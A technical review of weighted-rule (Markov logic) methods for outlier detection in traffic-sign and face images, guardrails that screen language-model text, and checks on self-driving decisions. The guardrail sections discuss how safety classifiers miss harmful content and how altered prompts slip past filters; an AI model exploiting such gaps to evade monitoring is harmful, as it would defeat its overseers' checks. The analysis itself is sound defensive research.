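The near-identical results for strict and weighted rules provide little evidence about how good the weights are. Positive weights can only reorder images that break rules, and at most about 0.13% of familiar signs break any. Any set of positive weights would therefore change AUROC by less than 0.05 percentage points.

Kirchheim and Ortmeier also varied the number of sign rules. With only a few rules, the method barely beat guessing. Performance rose steadily as they added more, and the stop-sign rule made an especially large difference. By the formula above, a rule helps in proportion to the number of unfamiliar images that the class network assigns to the rule's class and that break the rule. The stop-sign rule may have helped more because the network assigned more unfamiliar images to its class.

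### What the rules add to other detectors

Adding weighted rules to the ensemble reduced FPR95 on traffic signs from 0.86% to 0.54%. On the benchmark's 12,630 test signs, that is a drop from about 109 false alarms to 68 at a threshold that catches 95% of outliers. Strict rules reduced false alarms to about 61. Weighted rules also raised AUROC by 0.09 points, a gain Kirchheim and Ortmeier found statistically significant. But the difference in FPR95 between strict and weighted rules is smaller than either standard error, so weighted rules had no clear benefit over strict ones on signs.

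The rules improved all eight ordinary detectors that Kirchheim and Ortmeier tried, on both data sets. Some of this improvement probably comes from the extra networks used with the rules. The simple confidence baseline uses only the class network. Adding rules, and with them information from the colour and shape networks, raised its AUROC on signs from 98.96% to 99.60%. The ensemble reaches 99.80% with the same three networks and no rules, so averaging their confidence helped more than checking their labels for consistency. The ensemble is the fairest comparison for the rules, and on signs it improved the least when they were added.

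The benefit also depends on how good the networks are. With a ResNet-18, an older and weaker image network, the rules raised the ensemble's AUROC from 96.8% to 98.0%. With a vision transformer, the strongest network in the comparison, AUROC stayed at 99.9%, although FPR95 fell from 0.28% to 0.17%. The rules alone reached an AUROC of 90.3% with the transformer, which means roughly 19% of outliers passed.

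Strict rules did less well on other subjects in the 2024 results. On the benchmark of 16 primate classes, the rules reduced the ensemble's AUROC from 95.9% to 92.2%, mostly because the class network mislabelled many familiar animals. On 33 types of fruit, where the rules only checked that the colour matched the fruit, AUROC rose slightly, from 98.2% to 98.5%. ViM, a detector that combines internal features with logits and uses no rules, scored 99.6% on primates and 99.9% on fruit.

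The gains on signs also depend on the curve that converts the ordinary detector's score into a survival probability. Kirchheim and Ortmeier compared several curves, and their results imply these changes in AUROC, in percentage points, from adding weighted rules:

| Curve | Change for the ensemble | Change for ViM |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized extreme value | +0.08 | +0.33 |
| Uniform | −0.04 | −0.01 |
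| Normal | −0.73 | −1.34 |
| Generalized normal | −1.13 | +0.16 |
| Log-normal | −1.20 | +0.32 |
| No conversion | −13.64 | −13.31 |

The ensemble with rules outperformed the ensemble alone only when it used the generalized extreme value curve. Anyone applying the method to a new problem would need validation data to choose the curve, because a poor choice hurts performance more than the rules improve it.

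The row without conversion gives another reason to doubt that the released code follows the published formula. The ensemble's raw score is a negative confidence, and the rule score is also negative when the rules' total weight is positive. Their product would therefore be largest for confidently classified signs that follow the rules, giving an AUROC far below 50%. But the reported AUROC is 86.16%, exactly the same as for the rules alone, as if the ensemble had no influence.

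The best results on both data sets came from using example outliers. However, Kirchheim and Ortmeier do not report how well the network trained on those outliers performs by itself, so the contribution of the rules is unclear. The 2024 figures suggest that the good results on signs come mostly from the extra network. Strict rules alone missed about 28% of outliers, and adding the traffic-sign network reduced this to about 0.03%.

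### Searching for rules about faces

For CelebA, Kirchheim and Ortmeier selected 14 of the labels as predicates and built 702 candidate rules. Each candidate is either a single predicate or an implication, with negation allowed. Testing every subset would mean training 2^702 detectors, so they used a greedy search:

1. Start with an empty rule set.
2. Add the next candidate and learn the weights from familiar faces.
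3. Measure AUROC on a validation set of faces and outliers.
4. Keep the candidate if AUROC rises by more than one percentage point, and otherwise discard it.
5. Continue until every candidate has had one turn.

The result depends on the order of the candidates, because a rule that the search discards early never gets a second chance, even if a later rule would have made it useful. The search kept five rules:

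- Everyone is young.
- People with heavy makeup have grey hair.
- People wearing lipstick have grey hair.
- People wearing lipstick have no beard.
- People who are not male have no beard.

Weighted rules scored 84.1% on faces and strict rules 51.1%, but this is a poor test of strict logic. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that 47.0% of CelebA's training faces wear lipstick and 4.2% have grey hair. At least 42.8% of the faces therefore break the rule that lipstick wearers have grey hair, and strict logic rejects them all. A fair comparison would search separately for rules that work well under strict logic.

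The weighted rules raised the ensemble's AUROC from 83.4% to 90.4%. They raised the much stronger Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by only 0.9 points, with standard errors of 1.2 points without the rules and 0.9 with them. The improvement could still be consistent across matched runs, but Kirchheim and Ortmeier do not report a significance test for this comparison.

### Which sign should the odd rules have?

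The rule about heavy makeup and grey hair makes more sense given its weight. According to *SwordBench*, 38.4% of the training faces have heavy makeup. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) reports that practically all of these are women, while women make up only 15% of the people with grey hair. Since 4.2% of the faces have grey hair, at most about 0.6% can have both. About 38% of the faces therefore have heavy makeup without grey hair, which breaks the rule.

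A rule that fails in 38% of cases, more than the 25% expected by chance, should have a negative weight. The counting formula for a single rule gives −0.6. Fitting the rules jointly to these shares changes the sizes of the weights but not their signs:

| Rule | Share of faces that break it | Best weight alone | Best weight with the other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy makeup ⇒ grey hair | about 38% | −0.6 | −0.2 |
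| Lipstick ⇒ grey hair | about 46% | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Lipstick ⇒ no beard | 0.04% | 6.7 | 6.6 |

These weights follow from the published label frequencies and full maximum-likelihood training. The actual weights may differ because training stopped after ten epochs.

A face with lipstick, heavy makeup and no grey hair breaks both grey-hair rules and has an energy of about −1.4. This is lower than the energy of 0 for a face without lipstick or makeup, so the first face counts as more familiar. In this detector, the rules therefore describe what is unusual. They help if the networks detect lipstick and makeup less often in textures and landscapes than in celebrity faces.

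Such rules are closer to a small statistical model of six labels than to the prior knowledge in the traffic-sign rules. They also make the detector harder to interpret, because someone who reads only the rules would conclude that it treats grey hair as typical of women with makeup, when it has learned the opposite.

### Which outliers the search sees

The search used a collection of textures as outliers when measuring AUROC. The ordinary detectors had no outliers to learn from, so the comparison slightly favours the rules, although Kirchheim and Ortmeier list this version as unsupervised. The eight test sources did not include textures, so the search did not tune the rules directly to the test data.

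Without a minimum gain for each rule, the search overfitted. It kept 40 rules that improved validation performance but transferred poorly to the test images. Raising the minimum gain reduced the number of rules and the overfitting, but when the minimum was too high, the search discarded useful rules.

Kirchheim and Ortmeier then repeated the search with each of the eight test sources in turn and tested the resulting rules on the other seven. The rules usually improved the Mahalanobis detector, except those from the search on Gaussian noise, which made it worse. Rules that separate faces from noise may not separate them from photographs, so the search needs outliers similar to those the detector will be used on.

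Kirchheim and Ortmeier also warn that the search may build biases against underrepresented groups into a detector. They describe the rule that people who are not male have no beard as potentially "culturally or contextually insensitive". They argue that explicit rules make such biases easier to find, that learned weights can allow for exceptions if the training data contain enough of them, and that people can adjust the weights by hand.

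These safeguards work best for rules that look suspicious. The rule that everyone is young has a positive weight if most training faces are labelled young, and every older face then starts with a penalty. The grey-hair rules favour faces with lipstick over faces without it, and in CelebA almost all faces with lipstick are women's. Kirchheim and Ortmeier do not report false alarms by age or sex, so the size of these effects is unknown. A user would have to measure them before relying on the detector, for example to decide which portraits a system refuses to process.

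### When the networks make the same mistake

A rule can expose an unfamiliar image only if the networks' answers conflict. Kirchheim and Ortmeier tested this by replacing the separate traffic-sign networks with a single shared network that had a small output layer for each concept:

| Detector on traffic signs | AUROC, separate networks | AUROC, shared network |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules alone | 86.2% | 47.7% |
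| Weighted rules alone | 86.2% | 53.6% |
| Ensemble | 99.8% | 99.1% |
| Ensemble with strict rules | 99.9% | 57.0% |
| Ensemble with weighted rules | 99.9% | 98.9% |

With a shared network, both kinds of rules were close to useless on their own. Adding strict rules to the ensemble cut its AUROC from 99.1% to 57.0%, while weighted rules lowered it only slightly. Kirchheim and Ortmeier had expected a drop, since they used separate networks because a shared one risked correlated errors.

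Correlated errors cannot fully explain the result, however. An AUROC of 47.7% means that familiar signs broke the rules more often than outliers did, by 4.6 percentage points on average. At least 4.6% of familiar signs must therefore have broken a rule, far more than the 0.13% in the 2024 experiments with separate networks. The shared network apparently also made more mistakes on familiar signs, perhaps because a few training runs went badly. Those mistakes would also explain why weighted rules did better than strict ones here, because training can reduce the weight of a rule that familiar signs often break.

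Separate networks do not guarantee independent errors. If the networks labelled outliers uniformly at random, only 2.5% of the outliers would satisfy the rules, but about 28% did. The networks may favour a few common labels for unfamiliar images, or they may make related mistakes because they have the same architecture and learn from the same images.

The labels are a further source of dependence, because a sign's class completely determines its colour and shape in the training data. A "colour" network can therefore reach perfect training accuracy by recognising a stop sign and outputting "red", without detecting the colour itself. Given a blue stop sign, it might still output "red", and the outputs would violate no rule. Testing the networks on repainted signs would show whether this happens.

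### Are classifiers the wrong tool?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to detecting unfamiliar inputs with any classifier trained only on familiar classes. Such a classifier learns what separates those classes from each other. Some detectors measure how far an image's internal features are from the training features, and others measure how uncertain the classifier is about the image's class, but neither is the same as measuring whether the image comes from a different distribution.

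In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. It had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis detector separated dogs from the three trained classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

Li and colleagues measured how much information the features contain by training an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar features. Even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC on a difficult ImageNet benchmark was more than 5 points below perfect. Ordinary detectors did worse because they had no way to identify in advance which features would matter. Choosing the most useful features for a particular set of outliers improved the Mahalanobis detector by more than 10 points on average, but features that suited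 one set could harm detection of another.

Confidence can mislead in a different way, because many familiar images are ambiguous when they show several objects, while unfamiliar images can receive very confident labels. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, confidence-based detectors accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average across 14 networks. Combining features with confidence did not consistently help. Ensembles and Bayesian methods estimate uncertainty about the model's parameters. This uncertainty shrinks with more familiar data, even though unfamiliar images still exist.

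Rules avoid part of this objection because they check whether several answers are compatible with outside knowledge. In one of Kirchheim and colleagues' examples, the class network labelled an unrelated image a priority-road sign with 100% confidence. The colour network reported red, which broke the rule that priority-road signs are yellow. The class network's confidence alone would not have flagged the image.

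But the rules depend on labels from classifiers trained on familiar images. If an unfamiliar image produces the same labels as a familiar one, it gets the same rule score, whatever the weights. In the example with cats and dogs, a rule about ears would help only if an ear network had learned to tell cat ears from dog ears. Training networks on additional concepts can make them learn distinctions that the class network does not learn. The colour and shape labels for traffic signs add few such distinctions, because a sign's class already determines its colour and shape.

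Searching for face rules also means choosing features without knowing the outliers. The poor results after searching on Gaussian noise are an example of this problem. Traffic sign rules have an advantage because people can write them from traffic regulations, without examples of outliers.

Li and colleagues also tested an extra class for "anything else", which resembles the optional in-distribution predicate. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the familiar classes. Likewise, the near-perfect traffic-sign results obtained with example outliers may not extend to foreign or repainted signs.

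Li and colleagues point out that many applications need a model to cope with harmless changes instead of flagging them. For example, a faded stop sign may break the colour rule, but a car should still stop. The car's software can use a rule violation to detect that something is unusual, but it still needs a safe way to respond.

Some apparent failures of detectors come from faulty benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a widely used test whose "unfamiliar" images included a class from the training data. Correcting this error raised AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The paper still finds a gap between oracles and ordinary detectors on other data, and presents its result as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument.

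### Later work on checking rules in images

As of early December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of the traffic-sign or face results. The closest later work, *When Rule Violations Are Rare* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026), also checks rules over learned visual concepts but does not use Markov logic. Its anomalies are images or videos that break a rule according to human or computer-generated labels, so its experiments test rule checking more directly than tests with landscape photographs do.

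Their baseline keeps the networks' uncertainty, which Kirchheim and Ortmeier's detector discards. If the networks give A and B probabilities p_A and p_B, the baseline assumes the two are independent and estimates the probability that "if A then B" fails as p_A(1 − p_B). Its average AUROC was 99.95% for rules about the objects in simple computer-generated scenes, but only 75.0% for rules about collisions and their timing in similar videos, where the concepts depend strongly on each other.

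A network trained to evaluate the rules only on images that obey them can learn to answer "satisfied" every time. In Ascárate and colleagues' main tests, such a network had an AUROC of 50%. They address this with "chimera" training, which pairs the features of one image with those of another. For the rule "if there is a baby, an adult is watching it", they could pair features from a video with a baby with features from a video without a watching adult. The correct answer for this pair is logically "violated", even though no real training video shows that combination.

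| Data | Independent concepts | Chimera training |
|---|---|---|
| Videos of colliding objects | 75.0% | 83.3% |
| Everyday photographs | 82.1% | 89.9% |
| Videos of people and objects | 49.0% | 72.4% |

A single network trained on chimeras did nearly as well as one with a separate module for each logical step, so most of the gain came from training on these artificial violations. Similar training might help a traffic-sign system recognise conflicts between a sign's class and its colour, but only if its features still capture the real colour of a repainted sign.

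Ascárate and colleagues are also concerned that rules mined from biased data can reflect accidental correlations and raise the anomaly scores of legitimate but underrepresented cases. Writing a rule as an implication limits the damage because the rule applies only when its "if" part holds, but they do not consider this a complete solution.

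## How can weighted rules check a model's decision?

An outlier score rates a whole world, but many decisions depend on a single predicate, such as whether a chatbot message is unsafe or whether a self-driving car should accelerate. A Markov logic network computes the probability that the predicate is true, given the classifiers' outputs, by adding up the probabilities of the worlds in which it is true. If the outputs conflict with a rule, the result depends on the rule's weight and on how confident each classifier is.

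### Is this text unsafe?

*R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) uses this method in a guardrail, a program that screens text going into or out of a language model. Classifiers estimate the probability that a text belongs to each of several categories, such as self-harm or violence, and that it is unsafe overall. Direct rules link a category to the overall unsafe label, as in "self-harm implies unsafe". Indirect rules link categories to each other, as in "instructions for self-harm imply self-harm".

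R2-Guard gives each possible world x the factor

F(x) = Πⱼ qⱼ(x) · exp(Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(x))

Here qⱼ(x) is the classifier's probability for predicate j if the predicate is true in x, and 1 minus that probability if the predicate is false. The text is the only object, so nᵢ(x) is 1 if x satisfies rule i and 0 if not. The probability that the text is unsafe is the sum of F over the worlds where "unsafe" is true, divided by the sum of F over all worlds.

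Suppose the classifiers give self-harm a probability of 0.9 and unsafe a probability of 0.4, and the only rule is "self-harm implies unsafe", with weight 2:

| Self-harm | Unsafe | Classifiers' factor | Rule's factor | F | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.36 | 7.39 | 2.66 | 67.5% |
| true | false | 0.54 | 1 | 0.54 | 13.7% |
| false | true | 0.04 | 7.39 | 0.30 | 7.5% |
| false | false | 0.06 | 7.39 | 0.44 | 11.3% |

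The two worlds where the text is unsafe have 75% of the total, so the rule raises the probability of "unsafe" from 0.40 to 0.75. It also lowers the probability of self-harm from 0.90 to 0.81, because a low "unsafe" score is evidence against self-harm. Kirchheim and Ortmeier's outlier detector would have rounded the two scores to "true" and "false" and recorded one broken rule. R2-Guard keeps the scores and uses them to estimate which classifier is more likely to be wrong.

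With indirect rules, a high score in one category can raise the probability of "unsafe" through another category. In one example, "instructions for self-harm" scores 0.9, while "self-harm" and "unsafe" both score 0.4. The direct rule "self-harm implies unsafe", with weight 2, raises the probability of "unsafe" to 0.50. Adding the rule "instructions for self-harm imply self-harm", also with weight 2, raises it to 0.65.

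### A classifier's confidence is a weight

The classifiers' probabilities fit into ordinary Markov logic. If a classifier gives a predicate probability p, the predicate contributes a factor of p to worlds where it is true and 1 − p to worlds where it is false. Only the ratio p/(1 − p) affects the result, because a factor common to all worlds cancels. A rule consisting of that single predicate, with weight

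w = ln(p/(1 − p))

has exactly the same effect. The weight is the log-odds of the classifier's probability. In the example, the scores of 0.9 and 0.4 become the rules "the text is about self-harm", with weight 2.20, and "the text is unsafe", with weight −0.41. Together with the implication, they form a network of three rules, whose weights change with every text except for the implication's.

This is soft evidence, which makes a predicate more or less probable without settling whether it is true. A score of 0.5 has weight 0, so it has no effect. A score of 0.99 has weight 4.60, and a score of exactly 1 has infinite weight, which turns the report into a hard rule.

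Overconfident classifiers can therefore overpower the rules. For one direct rule, the new odds of "unsafe" are the old odds divided by

1 − s + s·e^(−w)

where s is the category's score. Even an infinite weight can multiply the odds by no more than 1/(1 − s), which is 10 when s is 0.9. In the example, a hard rule would raise the probability of "unsafe" only to 0.87. If the "unsafe" classifier had wrongly reported 0.001, a hard rule would raise that to just 1%.

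The formula also treats the classifiers' scores as independent evidence, although they all come from the same text. Suppose two categories are nearly synonymous, both score 0.9, and each has a direct rule with weight 2. One category alone would raise the probability of "unsafe" from 0.40 to 0.75. Both together raise it to 0.93, though the second score adds almost no information. Low scores also add up, so ten unrelated categories that each score 0.05 would raise the probability from 0.40 to 0.51.

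This accumulation can be useful when several scores fall just short of a threshold. The conference version of *R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2025) gives the example of a disturbing text that scored 0.32 for self-harm, 0.42 for self-harm intent, 0.45 for sexual content and 0.48 for "unsafe". No score reached 0.5, but the rules raised the probability of "unsafe" to 0.63. Three direct rules with a weight of about 0.62 each would be enough to produce this rise.

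An alternative is to learn how much to trust each classifier instead of using the confidence it reports. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach to defend road-sign classifiers. It treats each classifier's yes-or-no output as a known fact and connects it to the final answer by a rule with a learned weight. An unreliable classifier can then get a low weight even if its reported confidence is always high.

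### Learning weights from invented scores

Kang and Li offer two ways to fit the weights of R2-Guard. "Real learning" uses texts that people have labelled safe or unsafe. "Pseudo-learning" needs no texts at all:

1. Draw a random score between 0 and 1 for each category.
2. Discard draws that contradict an indirect rule, such as a score above 0.5 for "instructions for self-harm" with a score below 0.5 for "self-harm".
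3. Label the draw unsafe if any category scores above 0.5, and safe otherwise.
4. Adjust the weights so that R2-Guard's output matches the labels as closely as possible, measured by cross-entropy.

Both methods maximise the conditional likelihood of the label given the scores. The true categories are hidden, unlike in the earlier examples of weight learning, and the program sums over them. The objective may therefore not be concave, so training can end at different weights depending on where it starts.

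In tests on two labelled text data sets, ToxicChat and BeaverTails, Kang and Li found that pseudo-learning performed about as well as real learning. They conclude that the method does not need training texts from the setting where it will run. But good performance is weak evidence that the weights reflect human judgements of harm, because the invented labels encode only the principle that one high score is enough to make a text unsafe. The labels may also be unbalanced. With ten unrelated categories, all ten scores fall below 0.5 in only one draw out of 1,024, so almost every example is labelled "unsafe" unless the program rebalances them.

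Real learning captures some of the relationships between categories. On BeaverTails, rules about five categories tended to get higher weights when the categories they connect were more strongly correlated. The correlation coefficient between the weights and the category correlations was 0.80.

### How well did the rules filter text?

In 2024, Kang and Li compared R2-Guard with existing guardrails on six data sets, measuring the area under the precision–recall curve. They built one of the data sets, TwinSafety, from pairs of safe and unsafe texts that differ by only a few words. The most informative comparison is with an ensemble that uses the same category classifiers and takes their highest score.

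| Data set | Best single guardrail | Highest category score | R2-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Mod | 0.870 | 0.876 | 0.926 |
| ToxicChat | 0.885 | 0.882 | 0.903 |
| XSTest | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.878 |
| Overkill | 0.855 | 0.879 | 0.921 |
| BeaverTails | 0.789 | 0.797 | 0.830 |
| TwinSafety | 0.737 | 0.653 | 0.758 |

R2-Guard scored highest on every data set and averaged 0.869, against 0.816 for the ensemble. A faster version based on probabilistic circuits had the same average. Kang and Li report a 30.2% improvement on ToxicChat, but this is relative to LlamaGuard, which scored 0.698 there. Another guardrail had already reached 0.885, so the improvement over that one was smaller.

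The comparison with the ensemble also doesn't isolate the effect of the logical rules. The ensemble takes the maximum score and discards the rest, so any method that combines all the scores might do better. A logistic regression on the same scores, without rules, would have been a useful control. The conference version reports that direct and indirect rules both contribute, which is some evidence that the links between categories matter.

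An operator can add a category without retraining the existing classifiers. Kang and Li added categories for hate, sexual content, harassment and violence one at a time, each with its own classifier and rules, and R2-Guard performed well on each category once its classifier was added.

Another test used harmful prompts that attackers had altered to slip past a filter. R2-Guard flagged an average of 86% of the prompts across eight kinds of attack, and the ensemble flagged 67%. But every prompt was harmful, so a filter that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Direct rules with positive weights always raise the probability of "unsafe", and both systems used a threshold of 0.5, so part of the difference may come from R2-Guard being more likely to flag any text, harmful or not.

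### Guardrails since 2024

Many newer guardrails are language models that write out or otherwise learn a chain of reasoning before they give a verdict. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, report an average F1 score across 13 benchmarks that is 21.02% higher than that of LLaMA Guard 3, a successor to the LlamaGuard model in Kang and Li's comparison. Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RSafe*, report better generalisation to new categories of harm, and such generalisation was one of the main arguments for editable rules. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (October 2026) reported an F1 score of 83.69% on ToxicChat. These results make the guardrails of 2024 a dated baseline, but they do not show whether the newer systems beat R2-Guard, because F1 measures performance at one threshold and Kang and Li's measure covers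 all thresholds.

Explicit logic is still in use, for example in *PL-Guard* (2026), which bases a guardrail on probabilistic logic. But no rule can make up for a classifier that misses the harm altogether. If self-harm scores 0.01 instead of 0.9, the rule in the first example raises the probability of "unsafe" only from 0.400 to 0.402. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) shows mathematically that such misses exist in three classifiers trained to detect toxic text, all of which had gaps within the regions that represent harmful content.

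### Should the car accelerate?

*SafeAuto* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Markov logic to check a driving decision. A multimodal language model, which processes video as well as text, uses footage of the road to propose an action in words, such as "the car is slowing down to stop". A Markov logic network then compares the proposal with traffic rules that GPT-4o, another language model, extracted from the California Driver Handbook.

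For BDD-X, a data set of driving videos with written descriptions, the network has 35 rules and two kinds of predicates:

- Observed predicates describe the situation. They include the action that the model proposes, the signs and lights that an object detector finds, and the car's recent motion.
- Unobserved predicates describe what the car should do. There are 16 of them, including Accelerate, Stop and TurnLeft.

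Sixteen rules, such as "if the model proposes accelerating, accelerate", favour following the proposal. Nine favour continuing the recent motion, and ten concern signs and lights. Training chooses the weights that make the correct actions most probable given the observations. It uses real drives and simulated situations, including dangerous ones that are missing from the data.

To check a proposal, the program searches a fixed list of action combinations for the most probable one given the observations. Using a fixed list keeps the search small. The list includes some odd entries, such as accelerating and decelerating together, perhaps because one description can cover several seconds of driving.

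If the network's answer contradicts the proposal, the program queries the driving model again. For BDD-X, it adds an instruction such as "The ego vehicle should stop", where the ego vehicle is the car itself. For DriveLM, a data set of multiple-choice questions about driving, it removes the options the network has ruled out. The language model still generates the final answer in both cases.

The rules need as much scrutiny as the weights. Zhang, Yang and colleagues introduce the method with the example "red light implies stop", but the red-light rule in their BDD-X list only forbids accelerating, passing on the left and yielding. Suppose the light is red, the car has been moving at a steady speed, and the model proposes accelerating. With invented weights, three possible actions compare as follows:

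| Action | Red light ⇒ do not accelerate (weight 5) | Proposal to accelerate ⇒ accelerate (weight 2) | Steady speed so far ⇒ keep going or accelerate (weight 1) | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Keep going | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Stop | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The network correctly rejects accelerating, but it ranks driving through the red light above stopping. Any positive weights would put these two actions in that order, whatever the training data, because stopping breaks every rule that driving on breaks, plus one more. The 35 rules have other gaps too. For instance, none of them mentions pedestrian-crossing signs, which the detector reports.

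### What the traffic rules add

SafeAuto as a whole answered 74.6% of the DriveLM behaviour questions correctly, 13 points more than the previous best system. Most of that gain does not come from the rules. The system also has a new way of training the model to predict numbers, and it retrieves similar past drives for the model to consult. Removing only the rules shows their contribution:

| | BDD-X: correct action | BDD-X: rule violations | DriveLM: correct answer | DriveLM: rule violations |
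|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rules | 91.00% | 5.90% | 74.01% | 1.03% |
| With the rules | 92.18% | 4.50% | 74.60% | 0.75% |

This amounts to about 25 more correct actions and 30 fewer violations on the 2,123 test cases in BDD-X, and four more correct answers and about two fewer violations on the 685 cases in DriveLM. On DriveLM, the rules helped more when the driving model was weaker. Without the retrieved drives, they raised accuracy from 63.21% to 66.86%. On BDD-X, they added only about one percentage point with or without the retrieved drives.

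The observed predicates helped the model far more in retrieval than in checking decisions against rules. Retrieval raised accuracy on BDD-X from 61.94% to 91.00% when the search for similar drives used the detected signs, lights and recent motion, but it gave no improvement without those predicates.

The network also depends heavily on the proposal it is supposed to check. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues removed the predicates for the proposed action, accuracy on BDD-X fell from 92.18% to 49.88%. Signs, lights and recent motion seldom determine what a car should do next, so the network mostly confirms the proposal and occasionally rejects it.

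Some violations remain after the check because other rules can outweigh a traffic rule with a finite weight, and because the language model may not follow the corrected instruction. Giving the traffic rules infinite weight would remove the first cause, but a single detector error, such as mistaking a shop sign for a red light, could then block a correct action.

### Hazards that develop over time

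SafeAuto's traffic rules cover signs, lights and lane markings, but not a cyclist drifting into the car's path. *GuardAD* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) adds rules about other road users and about how a scene changes. It uses a Markov logic network whose rules refer to the previous four time steps. The network's probabilities have the standard Markov logic form. The paper calls the network "n-th order Markov", a term separate from Markov logic that means only the last n steps influence the present.

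The weights determine which safety requirements are active, such as "stop or decelerate". In the last step, if the proposed action violates even one active requirement, the program describes the problem to the driving model and prompts it for a new action.

On a benchmark of accident scenes, GPT-4o judged whether each answer would have led to an accident. For the DriveLM driving model, the accident rate was 64.1% without a safeguard, 56.1% with SafeAuto and 35.6% with GuardAD. A version of GuardAD limited to the car's own actions and fixed traffic rules reached 48.3%, so the rules about other road users account for 12.7 points of GuardAD's 28.5-point reduction.

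Forcing the car to stop or slow down after every violation reduced the accident rate further, to 28.7%. But the quality score for the model's driving answers fell to 38.2, compared with 42.4 with no safeguard and 52.2 with the full GuardAD. An evaluation that counts only accidents would therefore favour a car that brakes too readily.

### Comparing a world with and without the action

The probability of a world depends on how many facts the model describes. This is a problem for a simpler check that blocks a proposed action if the world containing it has too low a probability. With two predicates and the rule "if the light is red, the car does not accelerate" at weight 3, the probabilities are the same as in the earlier four-world example, 0.016 for the world that breaks the rule and 0.328 for each of the others. A threshold of 0.1 separates them.

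Adding ten yes-or-no facts that no rule mentions, such as whether the car is blue, splits each world into 1,024 equally probable ones. A world that satisfies the rule then has a probability of only 0.0003, so the same threshold would block every action. New rules or weights also shift the probabilities, because they change Z.

Comparing two worlds that differ only in the action avoids most of this. The irrelevant facts are the same in both, and so is any broken rule that does not involve the action, such as a contradiction between two sign detectors. Their contributions to the energy cancel. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *SHIELDAGENT*, allow an action if

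P(world with the action) − P(same world without the action) ≥ ε

where ε is a threshold that the user chooses.

How steady this difference is depends on Z. If Z covers only the two worlds in the comparison, their probabilities add up to 1 and the difference is

tanh((E(without) − E(with))/2)

At a red light, accelerating has energy 3 and not accelerating has energy 0. If Z covers only these two options, the probability of accelerating minus the probability of not accelerating is −0.91, however many irrelevant facts the model contains. If Z covers all possible worlds, the difference is −0.31 with two predicates and −0.0003 after adding ten irrelevant facts. A threshold of −0.01 would then let the car accelerate at a red light, so only the sign of the difference is reliable.

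The choice of ε also depends on whether any rules favour acting. A rule that only forbids an action can make the difference negative but never positive. If all the rules are prohibitions with positive weights, any ε above 0 blocks every action, including those that no rule forbids. A positive threshold therefore makes sense only if some rules favour acting, such as SafeAuto's rules for following the proposal.

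The comparison also needs a specific alternative. "Not accelerating" could mean braking or keeping the same speed, and at a red light that difference matters most. A rule that only forbids accelerating gives both an energy of 0.

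## Can weighted rules test what a network has learned inside?

Outlier detectors and guardrails apply rules to a network's outputs, but rules can also refer to its embeddings, the vectors it uses to represent inputs. Inputs that the network treats as similar usually have nearby embeddings. Accuracy is a poor guide to this arrangement, because two networks can classify the same objects equally well but place their embeddings at quite different distances from each other.

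*On the Verification of Embeddings with Hybrid Markov Logic* (Shakya, Thapa Magar and colleagues, 2023) proposes using weighted rules to compare a network's embeddings with those of a reference network. The method estimates how probable a rule is given each network's embeddings. The tested network passes if the two estimates are close enough.

### Rules with numbers in them

Ordinary Markov logic can't use distances directly, because every grounding has to be true or false. Wang and Domingos (2008) removed this restriction in *Hybrid Markov Logic Networks* by letting a rule have any real number as its value. This value replaces the count of true groundings in the formula for a world's probability.

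A hybrid rule typically multiplies a numeric condition by a logical one, which counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. For example, *Hybrid Domains* (Sumner, 2010), a tutorial on mapping buildings with a robot, uses a rule that multiplies the logical condition "segment s is a door" by the numeric condition "the length of s equals the usual length of a door".

The soft equality a = b has the value −(a − b)², which is 0 for a perfect match and falls as the gap grows. Shah, Sarkhel and Venugopal (2025) note in *Disentangling Fine-Tuning from Pre-Training in Visual Captioning with Hybrid Markov Logic* that, with weight w, this acts as a Gaussian penalty with standard deviation 1/√(2w). At weight 50 the standard deviation is 0.1 metres, so calling a segment a door when its length is 0.2 metres off adds 2 to the energy.

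Inequalities are soft too, but the formula Shakya and colleagues published for them has a sign error. They give the value of D < τ as −ln(1 + exp(a(τ − D))), where D is a distance, τ is a threshold, and a controls how sharp the threshold is. This value is lowest when D is far below τ, so it penalises pairs that meet the condition. Their text, citing Wang and Domingos, calls the function a negative log-sigmoid, which is always positive, but the printed formula is always negative. Shah and colleagues, who also follow Wang and Domingos, use a function that rises as the inequality is better satisfied.

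There are two ways to repair the formula, and they behave differently in the rule that matters most here, "the distance between x and y is below τ, times: x and y have the same class". Take τ = 0.5, a = 10, weight 1, two possible classes and no other rules:

| Value of D < τ | At D = 0.2 | At D = 0.8 | P(same class) at D = 0.2 | P(same class) at D = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 + exp(a(τ − D))), as printed | −3.05 | −0.05 | 4.5% | 49% |
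| −ln(1 + exp(a(D − τ))) | −0.05 | −3.05 | 49% | 4.5% |
| ln(1 + exp(a(τ − D))) | 3.05 | 0.05 | 95% | 51% |

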